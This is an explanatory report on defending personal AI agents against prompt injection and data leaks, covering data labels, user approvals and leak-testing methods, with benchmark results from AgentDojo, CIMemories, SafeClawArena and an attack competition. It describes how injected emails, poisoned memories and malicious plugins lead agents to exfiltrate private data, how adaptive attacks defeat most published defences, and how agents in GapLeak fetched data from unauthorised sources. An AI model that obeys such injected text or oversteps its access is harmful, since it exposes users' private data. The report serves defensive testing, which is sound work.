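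A label restricts how data is used only if the software handling the data enforces it. If Tomas's assistant belongs to another company, Marta's software can limit what it sends but can't control how that assistant uses the data afterwards. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing permission doesn't recall information already delivered.

### Asking once instead of ten times

When labels block a useful action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. Existing systems often ask more than necessary because the planning model isn't given the rules that the code will enforce. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Prudentia, an agent built on Fides that gives the model the label on each piece of data and the rule for each tool. Before the model opens hidden text, it must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls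 it expects to make.

The agent can also ask the user to endorse a source. Suppose Marta receives an email with ten errands. If the agent reads it as untrusted text, the code may require her approval for each action. If she endorses the email first, she only has to answer once. The agent can skip the question when it needs to read something but not act on it.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals agents needed to complete AgentDojo's tasks. Agents using OpenAI's o4-mini needed 19.2 approvals with Prudentia and 36.8 with Fides, but completed slightly fewer tasks with Prudentia (73.2%, compared with 75.7%). With o3-mini, the difference in approvals was smaller, at about 17 for Prudentia and 18.8 for Fides. Prudentia also completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for any approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

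One endorsement is also riskier than one approval. If Marta endorses an email without noticing a malicious instruction in it, the assistant may carry out that instruction along with the rest. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would notice such an attack. Prudentia has no similar blanket permission for disclosing private data. It asks about each disclosure separately, because whether a disclosure is proper depends on the situation.

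#### How much asking people can tolerate

The o4-mini result is about one approval for every four completed tasks, so someone who gave an assistant ten such tasks a day would answer two or three approval requests. This figure leaves out requests that restricted notes from earlier tasks would cause, because AgentDojo starts each task with an empty memory.

No person answered these questions either. The researchers counted the actions that broke a rule and assumed the user would approve them. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw frequent security prompts began to approve them without thinking, but that research doesn't show how many questions an assistant can ask before this happens. Zhou and Zhang list reducing repeated requests as an open challenge. A developer should therefore measure how real users respond, including whether they reject bad requests mixed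 in with good ones.

### Who may relax a restriction on an old memory

Asking Marta each time gives the most accurate answer, because she can see the recipient and the purpose. It works less well for old memories, because after eight months she may not remember whether a note came from her clinic or a stranger's web page. The software should therefore show her the original source as well as the assistant's summary. When she approves a disclosure, the software should save the approved text as a new note with its own label. In the example above, "Thursday suits me" could become a trusted note that Tomas may read, while Monday's summary stays private.

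A standing rule saves Marta from answering the same question repeatedly. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, which applies a user's lasting rules first and sends only the requests they don't settle to an assistant that can ask the user. ZoneClaw's test for promoting claims is also a standing rule, though a model applies it. Marta could let Tomas learn which evenings she is free whenever she arranges to meet him. A rule that he may read her calendar would be too broad, since it would include the job interview. The software must keep such rules where the agent can't edit them, or an attacker could gain permission by poisoning the agent's memory.

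Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may invalidate a message waiting to be sent, so the code should check again just before sending it. Disconnecting a mailbox leaves behind the notes made from it, so the software should find them and ask Marta whether to delete them.

Automatic expiry is the riskiest way to relax a restriction, because time doesn't make a diagnosis less private or a malicious instruction trustworthy. An attacker who knew that untrusted labels expired after 90 days could just wait for a malicious instruction to lose its label. The tests of SPA, ZoneClaw and Prudentia don't cover expiry, so they provide no evidence that it can be made safe.

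Expiry works better when it ends permissions or deletes data than when it lifts restrictions. Marta's permission for Tomas to learn her free evenings could end after the dinner, and the software could delete data on the dates set in her inventory. For most memories, the best default is to keep the restriction for as long as the memory exists, use narrow standing rules for routine disclosures and ask the user about everything else. No standing rule should allow Marta's diagnosis to be shared with anyone except her doctors.

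## Testing whether an agent leaks

An agent's documentation and settings can't show that it doesn't leak data, as the leaks from Microsoft's code sandbox and Atlassian's Rovo made clear. Whoever is responsible for an agent therefore has to try to make it leak and record what data gets out. Marta shouldn't do this with her own accounts, because a successful attack would send out her real data.

### Setting up the test

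1. Create a made-up user with new accounts, a year of plausible mail, calendar entries, notes and memories, and sensitive facts like Marta's. Put a different canary in each place. A canary is a made-up secret that exists nowhere else, such as an invented clinic name or a random code, so finding it outside the agent proves a leak. If the letter and the memory name different clinics, the tester can also tell which store leaked.
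2. Seal the environment. Run the agent in a container (an isolated copy of its software) with a test mail server and local copies of websites, so that nothing reaches a real person.
3. Give the agent ordinary tasks with no attack. This measures how useful it is and catches oversharing.
4. Repeat the tasks with published attacks in the mail, web pages, documents and tool results that the agent reads. Run each combination several times, because a model can respond differently to the same text.
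5. Record every outbound channel, including displayed images, link previews, web requests, tool arguments, messages, generated files and traffic from the code sandbox. Before the real test, deliberately send a canary through each channel to check that the recorder catches it.
6. Start new sessions without the attacker and run ordinary tasks again, to see whether anything harmful stayed in memory.

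The agent in the container should be the real product. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks run a real model inside a small program written for the test. Such a program usually lacks the real agent's add-on loader, background scheduler and lasting memory, so the test can't find flaws in those parts. The paper's benchmark, SafeClawArena, runs OpenClaw and two related agents as a user would install them, and simulates only the Google accounts.

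### Recognising a leak

Searching for the exact canary gives no false alarms, but it misses encoded and reworded secrets. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) planted canaries, realistic fake identifiers and facts in ordinary language, then compared ways of finding them in 1,000 passages. Exact search found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for identifiers such as card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93.4%.

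The 8% partly reflects the test data, since only some of the secrets were canaries. Still, no exact search would find a leak such as an agent telling Tomas that the user has trouble with her kidneys. A tester therefore needs a judge to look for leaks that an exact search misses, in addition to canaries, which can show a leak with certainty.

The judge also makes mistakes. The complete method wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages, so if only 1% of the passages in a test contained a leak, about five out of six flags would be false. A person should therefore read every flagged passage and a sample of the rest.

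### Four separate scores

| Score | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Utility without attack | Tasks completed when nobody interferes |
| Utility under attack | Tasks completed correctly, with no harmful side effects, while an attack is present |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that achieve the attacker's goal |
| Share of canaries leaked | Canaries that reached someone who shouldn't have them, out of all those the agent could read |

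Combining these measures into one number would hide important differences. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. If two agents each leak data in 5 of 100 attacks, but one reveals a street name each time and the other reveals the whole mailbox, only the share of canaries leaked distinguishes them. The tester should report that share separately for ordinary tasks and for attacks, because oversharing and theft need different controls.

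### Tests that span sessions

Testing for lasting attacks requires at least two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the attacker's text during a task. The tester then removes that text, restarts the agent and gives it a related task. Ma and colleagues connected their sessions only through the agent's saved files, so any later effect must have come from those files. They also compared defences while keeping everything else the same.

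The tester should record separately whether the agent saved the false memory entry, loaded it later and acted on it. Checking the memory files is more reliable than asking the agent. *From Assistant to Double Agent* describes a check that searches OpenClaw's files for a marker the attack was meant to change. The tester should also run the later session with a clean copy of the memory, because if the agent still leaks, the false entry wasn't the cause.

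An agent can leak private information without an attacker by combining facts it learned in sessions months apart. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduced MemJoin, a benchmark for this risk. A tester can plant two or three facts in different sessions, each harmless alone, and check whether a later message from the agent reveals what they imply together.

### AgentDojo and its successor

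*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark used for many of the results in earlier sections, including those for CaMeL and Fides. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the attack where outside text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo uses ordinary code, rather than a language model's judgment, to check the simulated accounts after a test. The code checks, for example, whether the agent sent an email or moved money. AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't carry out a goal even when the user asks, its failure to do so under attack is no evidence of security.

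*AgentDojo* (2024) described its attacks as relatively simple and left stronger ones, and attacks through images, to future work. Since then, several defences have come close to a perfect score on the fixed attacks, so a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is now weak evidence by itself that an agent is secure. *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks are longer, require the agent to change its plans as it goes, and include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored all outside instructions could resist many attacks but would do badly on tasks that require it to follow some of them.

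### Theft of data seen during a task

AgentDojo's original data theft tests covered only data within the tools the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, June 2025) added tests for theft of any data the agent had read during its task. The injected text instructed a fictional banking agent to email personal data to an attacker.

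Researchers tested six models on 16 banking tasks: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Attempts to steal private data succeeded about 20% of the time for most models and 40% of the time for Llama 4. For most models, the share of the user's tasks completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack, so even a failed theft could disrupt the user's work.

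The attack's success depended heavily on the type of data requested. When the attacker asked for details such as an account balance and address but no password, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% of the time on Llama 4. Requests for only a password failed on every model except Llama 4. When the attacker asked for a password and one other detail, the models often revealed the other detail. GPT-3.5 Turbo also revealed the password in 18.75% of trials and Llama 4 in 12.5%, while the other four models never did. When the attacker asked for a password and two other details, most of the models revealed the password at least occasionally.

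These models seem to have learned to protect things that look like passwords, not to reject instructions from strangers. If so, they would protect Marta's bank code better than her diagnosis. The models are now several generations old, but a tester should still plant canaries of many kinds, because an agent that passes a test containing only passwords might still leak other private information.

Alizadeh and colleagues then tested defences on GPT-4o. On the original 16 tasks, using an injection detector or repeating the user's request after each tool result reduced attack success to 0%, and limiting the agent to the tools it needed reduced it to 3.1%. When they added 32 tasks, none of the defences stopped every attack. Repeating the request became much less effective. The detector still stopped almost all attacks but made the agent much less useful. A defence can therefore appear perfect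 because the test has too few tasks.

### Benchmarks closest to a personal agent's data

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests web agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. The agents also receive private messages or notes that contain more information than the task requires. In *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), models receive about 147 facts about each of ten invented people and must write to doctors, employers, landlords and others. The table compares these two benchmarks with AgentLeak and SafeClawArena.

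| Benchmark | What counts as a leak | Who judges | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDAM, 2025 | The agent enters a private fact that the task doesn't need | GPT-4o | 10% to 46% of tasks, or 6% to 18% with privacy instructions |
| CIMemories, 2025 | A stored fact appears at least once in a message where it doesn't belong | DeepSeek-R1, using labels from GPT-5 | 15% to 69% of facts |
| AgentLeak, February 2026 | A fact outside the task's permitted set appears in any monitored channel, even between agents | Exact search, patterns, then a small Qwen model | 68.9% of runs with several agents |
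| SafeClawArena, June 2026 | A canary appears in one of nine output channels without authorisation | Automatic search | 20% to 70% of attacks |

The percentages can't be ranked, because each has a different definition and denominator.

#### AgentDAM

The paper warns that asking a model whether it would share a fact overestimates how well it protects privacy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the table comparing answers with behaviour seems to contain a mistake. Its behaviour column repeats the utility scores from the main results. If the privacy scores are used instead, GPT-4o approved of proper choices 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. The difference for GPT-4 Turbo was just two percentage points, and both Llama models protected privacy better in practice than their answers suggested. Asking a model about privacy is therefore an unreliable test,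 which can underestimate how well the model protects privacy as well as overestimate it.

*GapLeak* (November 2026) argues that limiting what information an agent should use doesn't limit what it can access. When a task lacked necessary information, agents looked for it in sources they weren't authorised to use, and a manipulated website then got them to disclose what they had collected. Tests should therefore include tasks with missing information, such as a form that requires a number the user never supplied.

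#### CIMemories

CIMemories shows how occasional leaks add up. After one task, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts it should sometimes have withheld. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and running each task five times raised it to 25.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed.

The labels cover only clear cases. GPT-5 judged each fact from the viewpoint of people with strong, moderate and little concern for privacy, and the researchers left out any fact on which the three judgments differed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* criticises the published data for lacking many labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

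Results from November 2026 suggest that the problem remains. *HEAMS* (2026) compared memory systems on 729 tasks with 1,914 facts that the agent should have withheld. The agent leaked 1.2% of these facts with no memory, 50.8% with all memories placed in the context window, and between 35.3% and 53.3% depending on which of four memory systems it used. A rule that recalled a memory only when the task needed it reduced the 35.3% rate to 16.7%.

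That rule also produced the highest share of answers that were helpful and leaked nothing, 46.0%. The agent without memory reached 33.2%, more than any memory system without the rule. Memory made answers more helpful overall, but many of them also leaked.

#### AgentLeak

AgentLeak's 68.9% leak rate counts any unneeded fact that one agent passed to another or put in shared memory, even if no outsider received it. The final answers leaked in only 27.2% of runs. The broad definition is useful because an attacker, a log or an insecure tool may later expose messages between agents, but testers should report internal and external leaks separately. These results come from five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

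#### SafeClawArena and other tests of OpenClaw-style agents

SafeClawArena contains 406 attacks that use add-ons, stored memory and settings, outgoing data and injected instructions. With GPT-5.4, 70% of the attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw, a version with extra security. Part of that improvement came from removing features, which also made the agent less capable. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 22% succeeded on each of the three platforms tested, so the extra security made almost no difference.

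Attacks that used malicious plugins always succeeded on the platforms without added protection, whichever model the platform used. These plugins run with the agent's own privileges and don't have to manipulate the model, so a better model can't stop them.

The benchmark also counts canaries in memory and log files, which an attacker may not be able to read, so its success rates, like AgentLeak's, partly measure exposure. In a smaller test, reported in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 12 of 15 attempts to send data out of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

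When an assistant serves several users, its design alone can determine its score on a leakage test. In *PiSAs*, a single agent shared by all users automatically has a visibility violation rate of 100%, because every user's facts are visible in the same place. The paper therefore leaves that design out of its detailed comparison of visibility violations, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

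Developers can tune a defence until it stops every attack in a published set, but a real attacker can then change the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to defeat them. Some of the defences protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The attacks came from automated searches that learned from each failure and from a competition with more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them.

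AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that rearranged or marked the text. An adaptive search for attacks raised both rates above 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, it raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. When the search had access to each injection detector's verdict and confidence score, three detectors failed more than 90% of the time and a fourth failed 71% of the time.

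In scenarios where the researchers tried both an automated search and human attackers, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A failed automated attack is therefore not enough to show that a defence is safe.

These tests favoured the attacker, who could try many versions and learn from the results. A stranger who emails Marta usually gets no such feedback, but he could first practise on his own copy of the agent, as the email attackers in one of the memory studies did. The 12 defences all relied on instructions, training, detectors or hidden checks, so the results don't measure how well fixed recipient lists or network limits would work. Those need their own adaptive tests.

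### The 2026 public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

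In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its answer gave no sign of it. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. The more resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but their answers often gave some sign of it, so the attack usually didn't count. For data theft, this scoring makes the models look safer than they are, because the attacker already has the data by the time the user sees the answer.

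Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, so the researchers may have missed some successes. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, and a stranger would rarely know that much.

The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on the weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus. A tester who only has attacks developed against weak models may therefore learn little about whether a strong model leaks.

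According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, the organisers have since repeated the competition with newer models, in further rounds through August 2026. Reflection has also entered its own model in a public contest against complete agent products, which should be closer to what Marta uses.

### Figures from the makers

AI companies report their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5, given earlier, are 0 of 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Shim and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against prompt injection one sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. Both companies have released newer models since.

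These figures don't show which company's model is safer, because Anthropic gives an absolute rate and OpenAI gives a ratio. A sixfold improvement could mean a fall from 30% to 5% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The tests also differ in their tasks, attackers and added safeguards.

Even two Claude models' rates can't be compared directly if they cover different numbers of attempts. Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the competition is for single attempts, while Opus 5's 2.0% is for 15 attempts. If 15 attempts against Opus 4.5 each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 7% of the time. On that basis, Opus 5 did better, although the two tests used different scenarios and definitions of success.

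### How much a number of trials can show

Suppose that an agent leaks nothing in 100 trials. Its true leak rate could still be about 3%. If each trial has the same independent chance *p* of a leak, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*p* is 2.95% for 100 trials and about 2.3% for Anthropic's 129 scenarios. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take around 3,000 trials without a leak.

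If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Small tests also leave a wide range of possible rates. Rehberger's five successes in ten trials against Claude's memory give a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76% for the true success rate. The three password leaks in 16 trials of GPT-3.5 Turbo give an interval of about 7% to 43%. Both intervals were calculated with the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

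#### When trials aren't independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. Suppose one attack email in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends 200 different emails has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who sends the same randomly chosen email 200 times has only a 1% chance, even though the average success rate per email is 1% in both cases.

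In CIMemories, the leak rate was 9.6% with one run per task and 25.1% with five. The five-run rate would have been about 40% if every fact had had an equal and independent chance of leaking, but some facts leaked repeatedly and others hardly ever. In the competition, 63 versions of one attack template worked across 21 scenarios and nine models, so many of the successes came from the same idea.

Repeating the same attack therefore usually adds less risk than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work. A confidence interval from a fixed test cannot account for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A tester should therefore report the number of different attacks and tasks as well as the number of trials, and calculate uncertainty from groups of related trials.

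### What a test report should state

A reader needs the conditions of a test to interpret its result. In the banking study, attacks that gave the correct names of the user and the model succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for attacks that named neither. Even such a small difference in the attacker's knowledge belongs in the report. For an assistant like Marta's, the main entries might look like this:

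| Condition | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can send mail and publish web pages, knows the user's name and the product, sees no answers |
| Attempts allowed | Up to 15 emails for each scenario, with a success if any of them works |
| Adaptation | Two people who knew the defences spent three days revising failed attacks |
| Memory state | A year of memories, restored from the same copy before each trial, except in tests across sessions |
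| Channels watched | Mail, invitations, images, web requests, tool arguments, files and sandbox traffic, but not link previews |

The report should also give the date and the versions of the model and agent, because an update can change the result. It should state what counted as a leak, who judged it and how often that judge was wrong. If the tester couldn't watch a channel, the report can't claim that no information leaked through it.

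If a test runs 20 different attacks 15 times each and finds no leaks, the 300 trials suggest that these attacks succeed less than about 1% of the time. But because the test covered only 20 attacks, up to about 14% of similar attacks could still work reliably. The test report should give both figures.
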